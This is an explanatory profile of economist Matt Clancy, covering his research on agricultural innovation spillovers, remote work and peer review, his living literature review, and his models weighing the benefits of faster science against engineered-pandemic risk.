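# Matt Clancy's career: from agricultural economics to funding research on innovation

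## Economics training and agricultural research at the USDA

Matt Clancy is an American economist of innovation who studies how markets, governments, universities and other institutions produce new knowledge and technology. He directs the Abundance and Growth program at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. His staff page there lists the Institute for Progress (a think tank), Iowa State University and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) as earlier employers.

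### Spillovers, social returns and the paper trail

A seed company that pays for research rarely keeps the whole benefit. Rivals study the new variety, university breeders learn from it, and a firm in another industry may borrow the technique. Economists use the term "knowledge spillovers" for research benefits that go to others who did not pay for the work. Galasso (2021), in *Comment on "The Roots of Agricultural Innovation"*, points out that these spillovers are one of the main justifications for government support of research. A company that captures only part of the benefit will tend to spend less on research than would be best for everyone.

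Customers can also gain from research when a manufacturer improves a tractor but raises its price by less than the improvement is worth to the farmer. Clancy, Heisey and colleagues (2019), in *The Roots of Agricultural Innovation*, follow earlier economists in calling this a "rent spillover" and reserve "knowledge spillover" for ideas that become available to other people's research.

The social return to R&D (research and development) is the total benefit to society from a dollar of research spending, including benefits the spender does not capture. In the 1950s the economist Zvi Griliches made a pioneering estimate for agriculture, calculating that research on hybrid maize had paid back about seven dollars per dollar spent, a return of about 40 per cent a year. Across studies of farm research published between 1965 and 2005, the median estimate was 45 per cent a year, or roughly ten dollars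 per dollar spent.

Such numbers may be unreliable. They usually come from a regression of farm productivity on past research spending, and the analyst has to decide how many years separate the spending from the result and whose spending to include. Public and private budgets can also trend together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Clancy and colleagues quote Julian Alston, who had published estimates of this kind himself, on their "potential bias and fragility". Spillovers from other fields can distort the results too. If a discovery in a medical laboratory raises milk yields, a regression that includes only farm research attributes the gain to farm research spending.

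Problems like this are also part of metascience, the study of how people fund, organise and carry out science and how they could do it better. Much of this research depends on finding a record of where ideas went. Paul Krugman wrote in 1991 that knowledge spillovers "leave no paper trail", and Galasso describes the economic literature on patents as a reply to him. A patent is a public document that describes an invention, names its inventors and usually its owner, and cites earlier patents and scientific articles. Economists can trace those citations back through millions of documents.

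### Degrees and the Economic Research Service

Clancy has economics degrees from the University of Cambridge and the London School of Economics, and a PhD from Iowa State, according to his page at the Institute for Progress. His doctorate is in economics, not agricultural economics. RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, dates it to 2015 and lists GianCarlo Moschini as his adviser.

Clancy worked on science policy at the USDA after his doctorate, according to Open Philanthropy's *Matt Clancy*. In *How deep are the roots of agricultural innovation?*, Clancy (2018) gave his post as economist at the Economic Research Service, the department's research arm. None of these biographies gives exact dates for the job, but his papers narrow them down. The earliest Service publication under his name in RePEc's *Matthew Spencer Clancy* is a November 2016 magazine article on falling public funding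 for farm research. The 2018 paper appeared in August, and by 13 May 2019 he was signing drafts from Iowa State.

Clancy studied innovation in general alongside his farm research, and the order of his publications suggests that the farm research did not lead him to the broader subject. In 2013, two years before his doctorate, he and Moschini published an article on patents, prizes and research contracts as incentives to innovate. In 2015 he circulated a paper on invention as the combination of existing technologies, with evidence from two centuries of patents. Two journal articles on the same theme appeared in 2018.

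### Mandates, carbon taxes and animal antibiotics

With Moschini, Clancy also studied how environmental policy affects the incentive to invent. Two market failures overlap here. A polluter does not pay for the damage it causes, and the inventor of a cleaner technology does not collect the full benefit of the invention. Governments can respond in several ways:

- A mandate obliges the market to use a set amount of the clean product, such as a biofuel, and so guarantees demand for it.
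- A carbon tax makes the dirty alternative dearer, which raises the profit from a good substitute.
- An R&D subsidy lowers the cost of the research itself, whatever happens later in the market.

*Mandates and the Incentive for Environmental Innovation* appeared as a conference paper in 2014 and in the *American Journal of Agricultural Economics* in 2018. *Pushing and Pulling Environmental Innovation* (2016) dealt with subsidies and carbon taxes. Subsidies "push" innovation from the supply side, while taxes "pull" it by changing what buyers will pay for.

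Clancy and Stacy Sneeringer studied medicines for animals. Limits on antibiotics are meant to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, but they may also make new animal drugs less profitable to develop. They examined this question in a 2017 conference paper, *Does Regulation Hurt Innovation in Animal Pharma?* Two more papers followed in 2018, one on the effect of generic competitors and the other on the cost of inducing new research. In 2020 they published a journal article on incentives for veterinary products that could help against resistance.

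This collaboration also produced a data set that Clancy used elsewhere. Patent offices classify most drugs by chemical structure, so their records do not distinguish cattle medicines from human ones. Since 1989, however, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published a yearly list of approved animal drugs and the patents that cover them, to help makers of generics. Clancy describes obtaining every edition from 1989 to 2015 and extracting the patents.

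### How old are the ideas in farm technology?

The 2018 paper used those patents and five other groups to examine the delay between research and its use. That delay greatly affects the estimated return, since a benefit that arrives in thirty years is worth less than the same benefit in ten. Clancy compared the publication dates of everything that farm patents cited between 1976 and 2016 with the dates for US patents as a whole.

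Clancy found that farm patents cite older ideas than other patents do, and that this tendency has grown stronger over the past few decades. Machinery and other hardware rely on old ideas the most. After adjusting for trends in patenting, he found that ideas from the 1970s and 1980s are cited more than ideas from the 2000s and 2010s. He suggested that newer research "may have been less useful at generating new ideas".

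His dates give only a minimum for the full delay, because scientists spend money years before they publish and farmers may adopt a product years after the patent. Even that minimum supported the longer of the delays economists had assumed. The delay also varied between fields, which is a problem for any study that applies one delay to all of agriculture.

### *The Roots of Agricultural Innovation*

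His most detailed study of spillovers, *The Roots of Agricultural Innovation*, examined how much of the knowledge behind farm technology comes from outside farm research. He wrote it with Paul Heisey of the Economic Research Service and with Yongjie Ji and Moschini of Iowa State, and it came out as a working paper in April 2020 and as a book chapter the following year. Clancy, Heisey and colleagues (2021) looked for traces of the ideas themselves instead of estimating a rate of return.

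They started from the 5.9 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2018 and picked out about 56,000 in six fields: animal health, biocides (such as weedkillers and insecticides), fertiliser, machinery, plant varieties, and tools for biological research on crops. They kept only technologies whose main use is agricultural. A patent on CRISPR gene editing, for example, counts only if it relates closely to farm research.

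The first method traces ideas through citations to earlier patents. The authors treat a cited patent as outside knowledge if it lies outside the six fields. They also sort the owners of cited patents by how much farming matters to them, based on the share of each owner's patents from the previous five years that were farm patents.

The second is citations to scientific journals. Public bodies such as universities and government laboratories hold only about 2 per cent of patents, far below their share of research, so patent citations alone would miss most of what they contribute. The authors classified 981 journals as agricultural science and all others as outside the field.

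The third method, which was largely new, uses the wording of the patents. For each field the authors collected words and short phrases that were absent from its patents before 1996 and common afterwards. They took the 200 or so most frequent, and three of them independently struck out terms that carried no technical idea, such as "combinations thereof". Then they searched all earlier patents for the terms that survived. For each term *c*, they calculated the share *s*ᵢ(*c*) of earlier mentions that came from knowledge domain *i*, and averaged over all *n* terms:

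*p*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ(*c*)

The result is the chance that a randomly chosen earlier mention of a randomly chosen term comes from domain *i*. Terms with no earlier mention form a separate category. This method can detect a use of an idea many steps back, whereas a citation shows only the last step in the idea's spread.

One of their examples is a 1998 patent from a veterinary pharmacy in Des Moines for a treatment of equine protozoal myeloencephalitis, a neurological disease in horses. The treatment uses pyrimethamine, a drug that chemists developed against human malaria in the 1950s. The patent cites ten others, including one for a malaria treatment owned by the Upjohn Company. Only 1.1 per cent of Upjohn's recent patents were agricultural. The horse patent also cites 13 journal articles, from both veterinary science and general parasitology. The word "pyrimethamine" appears in many earlier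 patents on human medicine, but the name of the horse disease had never appeared in a US patent before, so the authors count that idea as one that originated in agriculture.

The table gives the share of each kind of trace that leads outside agriculture. The patent column leaves out companies' citations of their own patents, and the last column uses only the terms that all three reviewers accepted.

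| Field | Patents | Patent citations | Journal citations | Earlier mentions of new terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal health | 414 | 92% | 82% | 93% |
| Biocides | 12,774 | 73% | 68% | 30% |
| Fertiliser | 2,554 | 69% | 60% | 76% |
| Machinery | 19,362 | 54% | 58% | 67% |
| Plants | 10,216 | 2% | 27% | 54% |
| Research tools | 10,872 | 43% | 66% | 71% |

Clancy and colleagues conclude that outside knowledge may matter as much to farm innovation as knowledge from agriculture itself. In animal health, fertiliser and machinery, more than half of the traces lead outside agriculture on every measure they used. Plant varieties are the clearest exception, but their patents are unusual. Monsanto and Pioneer hold more than half of them, and there is some evidence that companies in the field reuse a standard template. The third method, based on new terms in the patents, was helpful for biocides.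 Biocide patents mostly cite outside work, yet nearly two thirds of their new terms, typically names of chemicals, appear for the first time in a biocide patent.

Most of the outside knowledge comes from fairly close to agriculture. Companies with no farm patents own 55 per cent of all US patents but receive no more than 21 per cent of the citations in any field. Companies with a small farm business, often pharmaceutical and chemical firms, receive 69 per cent of the citations in animal health and 65 per cent in biocides. Biology and chemistry journals account for most of the citations to outside journals in every field except machinery. The finding that outside knowledge comes from close to agriculture is less certain, since a conglomerate's farm division may have little to do with its other laboratories.

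Patent citations are noisy evidence. In one survey that the paper cites, only 38 per cent of inventors had known of the cited patent before or during their work. Lawyers and patent examiners add references for reasons of their own. The 2019 draft defends the use of citations on the grounds that each one need only indicate the right broad field, a much weaker requirement than recording a real debt from one inventor to another. The overall picture held in a repeat of the analysis without examiners' citations.

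The result for machinery is weaker than the headline finding suggests. Among machinery patents granted after 2002, only 44 per cent of patent citations are to patents outside agriculture, and among the most highly cited machinery patents only 36 per cent are. The animal health figures wrongly count citations to failed veterinary drugs as outside knowledge, because the FDA lists cover only approved drugs. The study does not cover livestock genetics or farm software.

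Galasso found the chapter convincing overall but raised a harder problem, which is that nobody knows what share of citations to expect from outside a field. Suppose one field has 10 patents, another has 90, and each patent cites one of the other 99 at random. About 91 per cent of the small field's citations would go outside it, because it has so few patents to cite. The six farm fields hold about 1 per cent of US patents, so if they cited at random, about 99 per cent of their citations would go elsewhere. Farm inventors therefore cite one another far more than chance would predict, even in animal health. The chapter makes a good case that outside knowledge is a large input to farm technology, but it doesn't show whether agriculture borrows more than other industries do, which would require the same calculation for those industries.

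Galasso also noted that firms can license knowledge to each other. If a veterinary company pays a drug maker to use a compound, the citation looks the same as any other, but the drug maker has been paid for at least part of the benefit. Some of what the chapter counts as spillover may therefore be ordinary trade, and Galasso proposed combining citations with records of licensing, patent sales and lawsuits to find out how much.

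The authors tentatively concluded that governments that want more productive farms should pay attention to neighbouring sciences as well as agricultural research, and should be wary of setting priorities by narrow measures of past returns. The first recommendation seems well supported. But a share of citations does not show how much an extra dollar for biology would increase farm output, so the chapter offers little help in dividing a budget. Clancy and Wang (2023) returned to the link between spending and productivity, now for private research, in *The Impacts of Private Sector R&D on U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth*.

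## Iowa State, New Things Under the Sun and the Institute for Progress

Clancy left the USDA to teach at Iowa State, where he had earned his doctorate. By February 2021 he was an assistant teaching professor there and a progress studies fellow of Emergent Ventures, a grant programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen. Progress studies is a loose movement of people who want to know why living standards rise and how to make them rise faster. Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison helped to start it with a 2019 article in *The Atlantic*. There is little public record of Clancy's teaching, but the researcher Andy Matuschak mentions in his notes that Clancy tried spaced repetition, a way of memorising material by reviewing it at timed intervals, in his classes.

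### The case for remote work

In April 2020, Clancy (2020) argued in *The Case for Remote Work* that working from home would outlast the pandemic. The paper supports this with a decade of research from several fields. People who switch to remote work are about as productive as their colleagues in the office, or more so, at least in some industries. Technology has made it easier for firms to find suitable workers far away, and remote workers cost less because many people will accept lower pay in return for choosing where they live.

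Clancy drew his fourth reason from his own field. Economists had long explained expensive cities partly by knowledge spillovers, the ideas people pick up from others who work nearby. Clancy argued that this benefit had been shrinking and might no longer exist in many fields. He cited evidence from patents and academic collaboration that suggested people needed to be near one another less than before to share expertise.

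That October, the Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, published an edition of the report titled *Remote Work is Here to Stay*. According to this edition, the share of British workers who usually worked from home stayed just under 3 per cent from 1994 to 2010 and then rose to 4.7 per cent by 2019. It recommended tax relief on home-office costs, better broadband and more online education.

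The claim about productivity has held up least well. In *Working Remotely*, Emanuel and Harrington studied workers who answer calls. Before the pandemic, remote workers took 12 per cent fewer calls per hour than those on site. When everyone went home, the gap narrowed by 4 percentage points but did not close. They infer that remote work itself lowered output and that less productive workers had been more likely to choose it. They also found worse call quality and less investment in workers' skills. Clancy had limited his claim to some industries, so a study of one occupation does not refute it, but remote work ought to do well in call handling because the job is measurable and solitary.

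### Remote work in the federal government

Clancy and Ozimek (2021), in *The Case for a More Distributed Federal Workforce*, applied the argument to the US government. They wanted agencies to let staff who had worked well from home do so permanently, and to offer new recruits the same choice wherever the job allowed it. Agencies could then recruit from the whole country to fill the vacancies left by a coming wave of retirements. They argued that even if a person did a job 5 per cent less well from home, a national search that found someone 6 per cent better would make up for it.

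They estimated that about 20 per cent of federal jobs could become remote. About 40 per cent of federal workers were at home in September 2020, and slightly over half of remote staff in a separate survey said they could do their work with little or no disruption. For the 400,000 federal workers in Washington, Maryland and Virginia, a 20 per cent share is 80,000 jobs. A 2019 Brookings Institution report had listed 19 agencies in the area, with a total staff of 89,000, that the government might move elsewhere.

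One such move involved Clancy's former employer, the USDA's Economic Research Service. When the USDA relocated it to Kansas City, the agency lost at least half its staff because most of them declined to go. Remote work would spread jobs to poorer regions gradually, as vacancies arose, without forcing anyone to leave, and would also save money on offices. The US Patent and Trademark Office, which already let examiners work from anywhere, estimated that in 2019 it saved $52.1 million on office space and $23 million by keeping staff longer.

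The paper's pay calculation is slightly wrong, and correcting it strengthens the paper's case. Federal salaries in Washington included a local supplement of 30.5 per cent in 2021, against 16 per cent in the lowest band. The paper describes the difference as a 14.5 per cent pay cut, but it is 14.5 percentage points, and the actual cut is about 11 per cent (1.160/1.305 = 0.889). Living costs in Washington were 17.4 per cent above the national average, so moving to an average place lowers them by about 15 per cent (1/1.174 = 0.852). A worker who moved would gain roughly 4 per cent in real terms, slightly more than the paper's figures imply.

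The 20 per cent figure is less reliable. It is the product of two survey results from an emergency, and workers' reports of their own disruption do not measure output. Several of the paper's surveys came from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work where Adam Ozimek was chief economist. The authors conceded that systematic evidence on the long run was scarce and suggested a trial of several years, since nobody would move house for a shorter one.

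### A literature review that changes

By then Clancy was also writing a newsletter, *What's New Under the Sun*. The newsletter probably began around the start of 2020, since more than a dozen issues preceded the one on remote work. The website, *New Things Under the Sun*, launched on 30 August 2021. In *September 2023 Updates*, Clancy (2023) considers that date the project's real beginning because that was when he started revising old articles as new research appeared.

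In most of the articles, Clancy defends one narrow claim. A few longer "argument" essays build on these articles, including *Remote Work and the Future of Innovation*, in which he returned to distance and invention as a declared optimist. He added nine topic indexes in February 2023, and by that September the site held 68 claim articles and 3 arguments. He told readers in *Announcing a Site Index (and an AMA)* that he had used ChatGPT to draft the article summaries and then rewritten more than half of what it produced.

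In *What is a Living Literature Review?*, Clancy (2024) defines the form as a continuously updated online collection of accessible articles that synthesise research on a topic. One expert writes most of it and is responsible for its accuracy. Academic journal reviews also combine many studies, but they are often long, full of jargon and behind a paywall, and they are not updated as the field changes. News coverage is quick and readable but tends to report a single striking study. Clancy tries to combine the breadth of a journal review with the readability of a news story. Because he writes for outsiders, he also has to explain how each study reached its result.

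Clancy was unusual in committing to go back and revise dozens of finished articles. Little else about the project was new in 2021, since bloggers had long summarised papers and the web had always allowed corrections.

### What peer review knows

His April 2023 article on peer review is a good example of the method. Funders and journals ask experts to score proposals and papers, and Clancy wanted to know whether those scores predict later impact. *Science* had published a large study of the question in 2015. In *Study: Peer Review Predicts Success*, a news report from the day the study came out, Williams described the scoring system at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, as an accurate predictor of a project's impact.

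In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy starts from the same study, in which Danielle Li and Leila Agha followed more than 100,000 NIH projects funded between 1980 and 2008. Projects with better scores produced more papers, patents and citations, but that could happen without any insight from the reviewers. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, an annotated edition of the paper, gives the example of a system that rewards famous universities without reading the applications, which would look effective if those universities produce more cited work anyway. So Li and Agha compared applicants with similar records and institutions, in the same year and review panel, and most of the relationship remained.

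Clancy does not think the relationship is very strong. A proposal with a top score was twice as likely as one at the 10th percentile to produce a paper among the most cited one in a thousand. He thinks that with accurate reviewers it might have been something like ten times as likely. A reanalysis by Fang, Bowen and Casadevall found no predictive power outside the top few per cent of scores. Clancy's best guess is that the results differ because the reanalysis used raw citation counts, which a handful of hugely cited papers can dominate. In a footnote, he says that he prefers logarithms, which compare papers by proportional differences, and that both analyses find the scores not very informative.

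The other studies test the result in different settings:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Park, Lee and Kim (2015) | Normal NIH grants and lower-scored ones that 2009 stimulus money rescued | A 7% chance of a top-5% paper for normal grants, 4% for rescued ones |
| Card and DellaVigna (2020) | About 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals | Better reports went with more citations, even among rejected papers |
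| Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) | 139 submissions to three medical journals | A weak link among rejected papers, and none clear among accepted ones |
| Teplitskiy and Bakanic (2016) | 167 articles in a sociology journal in the 1970s | No significant link |

The stimulus study is useful because the government funded projects that reviewers had scored too low to fund, which almost never happens. The economics study covers rejected papers, so publication in a famous journal cannot explain the whole effect. The medical journals did worse in one respect, because they rejected the 14 submissions that were later cited most.

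Clancy gives the large samples more weight and suggests that the small ones may miss a weak effect. For the sociology journal, he repeats the authors' explanation that its reviewers mostly discussed whether an argument was sound and hardly considered its likely influence. He concludes that review scores contain a real but noisy signal. At best, a funder can use them to pick projects with perhaps twice the average funded project's chance of a hit. He allows that reviewers may be better at rejecting really bad ideas.

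Clancy's answer is more useful than the news report's, partly because he wrote eight years later and had more studies to draw on. But he also asked how large the effect was, and the figures for that were already in Li and Agha's paper.

### Revisions and a retraction

Five months later Clancy revised the article, after Misha Teplitskiy, a co-author of the sociology study, told him about papers he had missed. One covered 227 funded projects that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed, and it found the same noisy relationship. The other, by Clavería and colleagues, covered 2,744 proposals to a Spanish health research fund and was more valuable because it did not depend on citations. In 1996 Clavería and colleagues had new reviewers grade the completed projects from 1 to 10. The average grade was 5.0, and projects that specialists had originally rated "excellent/good" scored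 0.7 points higher than others. However, the new reviewers had read the original proposals as well as the results, so they may simply have shared the first reviewers' tastes.

The conclusion stayed where it was. A revision can also settle an apparent conflict between studies, as one did in May 2025 for the social return to R&D. One thought experiment put the average return on all US research at 67 per cent a year, while Fieldhouse and Mertens had estimated 140 to 210 per cent for government research outside defence. Clancy (2025), in *May 2025 Updates*, reports their reconciliation. They weighted the return on each kind of research by its share of post-war spending, with private research first, then defence, then other government research:

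54% × 55% + 26% × 25% + 20% × 175% = 71%

That is close to 67, but 175 is only the midpoint of their range. The ends of the range would give about 64 and 78 per cent, so the estimates are compatible but don't confirm each other very precisely.

To keep his promise to stay current, Clancy also used the same update to address a paper he had discussed in three articles. The paper, which Aidan Toner-Rodgers circulated in 2024, reported that an AI tool at an unnamed materials company made the materials researchers discovered more novel, and that the best researchers gained the most. On 16 May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that an internal review had found the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. Two MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, said they had no confidence in the data.

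Clancy removed the findings and told subscribers within eleven days. Two of the articles concerned "prediction technologies", such as gene maps and forecasting software, and the removed paper had been their only evidence on modern AI. In one of them, the other studies found that such tools narrow what researchers work on, and the paper had been the exception. Removing it made that article more consistent but reduced what it covered. The third article is based on a theoretical model and had used the paper only as an illustration.

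Clancy apologised for having been "taken in". He had read the paper carefully and thought its data were almost, but not quite, too good to be true. He did not tighten his standards, because he thought any workable check would do the project more harm than good. He wrote that the project's premise is that he publishes faster and hedges less than academics usually do, and that readers should treat the result as provisional. He would rather scientists put more effort into replicating the most influential papers than police every preprint.

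With the update, Clancy kept his promise to revise, and few journal reviews could have been changed so quickly. But he made the correction only after MIT had found the problem, which neither he nor his readers had caught. A correction on a website also does not reach everyone who read the original email.

### The Institute for Progress

The newsletter gave Clancy an audience among people who wanted to change science policy. *Progress is a policy choice* (Stapp and Watney, 2022) launched the Institute for Progress in Washington on 20 January 2022, to speed up scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". According to a later biography, Clancy's first title there was Senior Innovation Economist. He held that job for less than a year before joining Open Philanthropy in November 2022, and he stayed on at the institute as a non-resident senior fellow.

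Clancy announced a partnership between the newsletter and the institute around the time the institute launched, and the newsletter seems to have been his main work there. His articles that year covered the use of prizes to steer science, how often people make the same discovery independently, and whether science is getting harder. The institute was building a metascience programme at the same time. Institute for Progress' *Heidi Williams Joins IFP as Director of Science Policy* (2022) describes plans for research on government support of science and for direct work with Congress and the science agencies. Clancy's page at IFP lists only one piece, a September 2023 article with three proposals for bringing researchers and policymakers closer together, published after he had changed jobs.

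### Other authors and a quieter newsletter

At Open Philanthropy, Clancy could pay other people to write living literature reviews like his own, *New Things Under the Sun*. He wrote in *New Living Literature Review* that this was one reason he had been excited to join, and he announced the first review the funder supported, Florian Jehn's *Existential Crunch*, which is about the collapse of societies. In its 2024 call for authors, Open Philanthropy asked for a PhD or equivalent expertise and preferred neglected topics that matter for policy. The funding usually lets an author spend a quarter to a third of their time on the review.

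The call listed four reviews, including Clancy's own. Coefficient Giving's *Living Literature Reviews* now lists thirteen examples, on subjects including housing, patents, gene drives and reducing meat consumption. The form has evidently attracted authors, but there is much less evidence on whether policymakers use the reviews.

The evidence on Clancy's own influence is thin too. The newsletter had more than 13,800 subscribers in September 2023, a large number for a digest of academic economics. Specialists read it closely enough to send corrections and data. After an article on why large firms innovate differently, for example, an official at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, pointed him to a survey he had overlooked. Matuschak credits the newsletter with first helping him understand quadratic funding, a way of paying for public goods. These are signs of an attentive readership,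 but none of them shows that an article influenced a decision by a government or funder.

Clancy argues that having a single author lets readers get used to one person's judgement and learn how far to trust it. But that person's blind spots also affect every article. Unlike systematic reviews in medicine, his articles do not follow a published search procedure, so readers cannot tell which studies he looked for and failed to find. The peer review article had missed two relevant papers until an expert wrote in. The omission did no harm, but it might have if the missing papers had contradicted the article's conclusions.

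With a single author, output also depended on how much time Clancy had. He sent out about twenty issues in 2023. After taking over a larger programme in March 2025, he told readers of *What's New Under the Sun* that posting had become "extremely light" because his team was short of staff, and that he expected to write more once he had hired. The last new review article sent by email, on funding research in developing countries, went out in April 2025. Over the following year, subscribers received an update in May, a job advertisement, a notice about a new research paper, two lists of work by new PhDs, and an essay from his team's blog. The regular articles had not resumed by June 2026.

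## Open Philanthropy, 2022 to 2024: the risks of faster science and the debate on AI and growth

Open Philanthropy hired Clancy in November 2022 to lead its new Innovation Policy programme. It wanted the programme to drive economic growth "without unduly increasing risks from emerging technologies", and Clancy spent about a year studying those risks. Some of his new colleagues worried that faster science might do more harm than good. He found this frustrating at first, because economists of innovation mostly take the benefits of science for granted, but he came to think they shouldn't.

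He gave the case for the programme in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Spending on science comes to about $360 billion a year. Suppose that $1 billion a year spent on better scientific institutions made this money 10 per cent more effective, and that each dollar of science produces $70 of social value:

$360 billion × 10% × 70 ≈ $2.5 trillion a year

The same $1 billion spent on ordinary research would produce $70 billion, but a return of 70 to 1 was too low for an Open Philanthropy grant. Clancy made up the 10 per cent figure for the example. The calculation also assumes that the extra discoveries would be as valuable as the average existing one.

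A funder can refuse a dangerous project, but it can't ensure that general improvements to science, such as better peer review or easier immigration for scientists, help only harmless research. Clancy also doubted that anyone could predict far in advance which discoveries would prove harmful. He cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it is never possible to "separate the lions from the lambs". Video games, for example, created demand for the fast parallel chips that later made large language models possible.

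### What a year of science is worth

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023, revised May 2024), Clancy asks what the world would gain and lose if science stopped for one year. He adapted the idea from the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers, who had asked the same question about all R&D.

US income per person grows by about 2 per cent a year, and Clancy attributes half of that to new technology. In a 1994 survey, corporate research managers estimated that 20 per cent of their projects depended on public research. In 2018, 26 per cent of US patents cited a scientific article directly, and about 60 per cent cited one directly or indirectly. But inventors could keep using old science for a while. He settled on a loss of one quarter of a year's growth from technology, so technology would add 0.75 per cent to incomes that year instead of 1 per cent, and people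 would be about 0.25 per cent poorer in every later year.

He credits science with about 56 per cent of gains in life expectancy, mostly through medicine and partly through income. Losing a year of science would therefore set survival rates back by about seven months.

Nobody would notice these losses for decades. Clancy assumes a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in a rich country, and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. An engineered disease could cross borders in weeks, so the harm from a discovery may come long before most of the benefits.

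This makes the discount rate important. Clancy discounts the future because forecasts about it are less reliable, not because he thinks future people matter less. He assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help to predict a policy's effects. Transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of this, and other economic upheavals and disasters account for the rest. A benefit 74 years away then counts for 22 per cent of its full value (0.98⁷⁴ ≈ 0.22), while a harm 15 years away counts for 74 per cent.

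To combine gains in health and income, he used Open Philanthropy's scale, on which a year of healthy life is worth as much as a 1 per cent rise in income for 200 people for a year. He then compared the total with the benefit of giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. If science creates no new dangers, the average dollar spent on it does 69 times as much good, because billions of people each gain a very small amount over many decades.

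The figure depends heavily on how he models health. His first, simpler version gave a return of 331, because a lost year of science slowed population growth permanently. That version would also raise the $2.5 trillion in his illustration to about $12 trillion. In the version he prefers, the number of births is fixed and medical progress gradually slows. Coefficient Giving's *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* later cited his work alongside Jones and Summers's estimate of about $14 per dollar of R&D, and noted that his larger figure includes ideas that spread between countries.

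### The time of perils

Clancy uses "time of perils" to mean a period when advances in biology raise the yearly risk of a human-made catastrophe. Advanced laboratory work is difficult, which has so far helped protect the world from engineered pandemics, and he feared that AI would make such work easier. Speeding up science by a year brings the start of the time of perils forward by the same amount.

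He introduces the trade-off with a parent whose child will be born just as the danger begins. Let *d* be the extra chance of dying in each year of the time of perils, and let *U* be the value of a whole life. An extra year of danger costs 2*dU*, because if the child dies the grandchild is never born. The benefits arrive late, so only the grandchild gets them: a proportional gain *x* from higher income and *y* from longer life. The parent should want the extra year of science if

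2*dU* < (*x* + *y*)*U*

Clancy estimates *x* at 0.125 per cent and *y* at 0.261 per cent, so science is worth the risk as long as *d* is below about 0.19 per cent a year. In his full model the limit is 0.13 per cent, which is close to repeating the world's 2021 death rate from covid-19 every year.

To estimate the actual risk, Clancy used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which about 170 people forecast threats to humanity. Half were "superforecasters", people with a strong record in short-term forecasting contests, and half were experts on particular dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, and then debated them in mixed groups. The organisers rewarded accuracy on near-term questions and in predicting what other participants would say. Clancy used the answers of up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts.

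The median superforecaster put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 4 per cent. The median expert put it at about 10 per cent. To convert these forecasts into a yearly risk of death, Clancy allowed for the chance that AI or another upheaval would change the world first, assumed that the danger would jump once, around 2037 or 2038, and assigned an average death toll to each size of pandemic.

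| Clancy's estimates | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on a dollar of science, leaving out extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Yearly risk of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the long-run future at which a pause becomes better | About 19,000 years of today's global welfare | About 95 years |

He calculates that the superforecasters' estimate of the risk is like having an additional year of covid as deadly as 2021 every 48 years, and the experts' estimate is like having one every two and a half years. For this comparison, he rounded covid's death rate down to 0.1 per cent. The figures he cites, 10 million deaths among 7.91 billion people, give 0.126 per cent, which would make the intervals about 60 years and three years.

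Leaving extinction aside, the benefits of science are well above its harms under either forecast. The risk forecast by the experts would erase more than a quarter of the value of science, but it is less than a third of the break-even level. When the time of perils begins hardly matters. In the simpler model, an immediate start lowers the return under the experts' forecast from 239 to 227. However, Clancy called the evidence for a time of perils weak, because the forecast changes in risk were mostly much smaller than the uncertainty around them.

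### Whose extinction forecast?

The 2 per cent discount does not suit extinction, because extinction would certainly be permanent, while nobody can say whether a science policy will help people in a thousand years. Clancy therefore added a small yearly chance of losing everything that comes after the present era. He calculated how much that future would have to be worth, in years of welfare for today's eight billion people, for a one-year pause in science to be the better choice, but he did not try to estimate its actual worth.

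With the experts' numbers, 95 years is enough, and a person who discounts the future at less than about 1.4 per cent a year would prefer the pause. In 2023 the US government recommended a rate of 1.1 per cent for its longest-range decisions. With the superforecasters' numbers, a person would prefer the pause only at a discount rate of about 0.05 per cent or lower.

The choice therefore depends on two extinction forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 140. These forecasts are also the least tested numbers in the model, because the organisers asked about extinction only at the end and participants had debated it less than the main question.

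Clancy thought there was a three in four chance that the superforecasters were closer to the truth. One reason was that participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to be less worried. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this task put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4 per cent, and the worst fifth put it at 7 per cent. Another reason was that participants who worried more about AI also worried more about unrelated dangers. The third most worried about AI gave natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes a 0.14 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third said 0.01 per cent. Clancy suspected that naturally gloomy people become experts on catastrophe, whereas superforecasters learn from their failed forecasts.

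He also looked at track records. In a 2014 study, experts' middle estimates implied almost three biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, and there was apparently one. Clancy admitted that one more attack would have changed the result. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that superforecasters may be good at predicting the kinds of events that have happened recently, which would not help much with a catastrophe that has never happened. Clancy's reasons support leaning towards the superforecasters, but not with much confidence.

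Even if the experts are right, he saw two ways in which faster science might still be safe. The dangerous discoveries may already exist, in which case a pause would delay nothing. Or faster science may also bring forward the cures and defences that end the danger. He gave each an even chance, which left a 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk:

25% × 50% × 50% ≈ 6%

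Clancy acknowledged that a 6 per cent chance of a very large loss can outweigh a 94 per cent chance of a modest gain. He declined to work out the total because he distrusted models that extrapolate far beyond experience, and he regarded his own as closer to a thought experiment. On his figures, the expected loss would exceed the ordinary benefits of science once the future is worth more than roughly 2,000 years of today's welfare. That rough estimate leaves out the chance that faster science would make extinction less likely, so the true threshold could be much higher.

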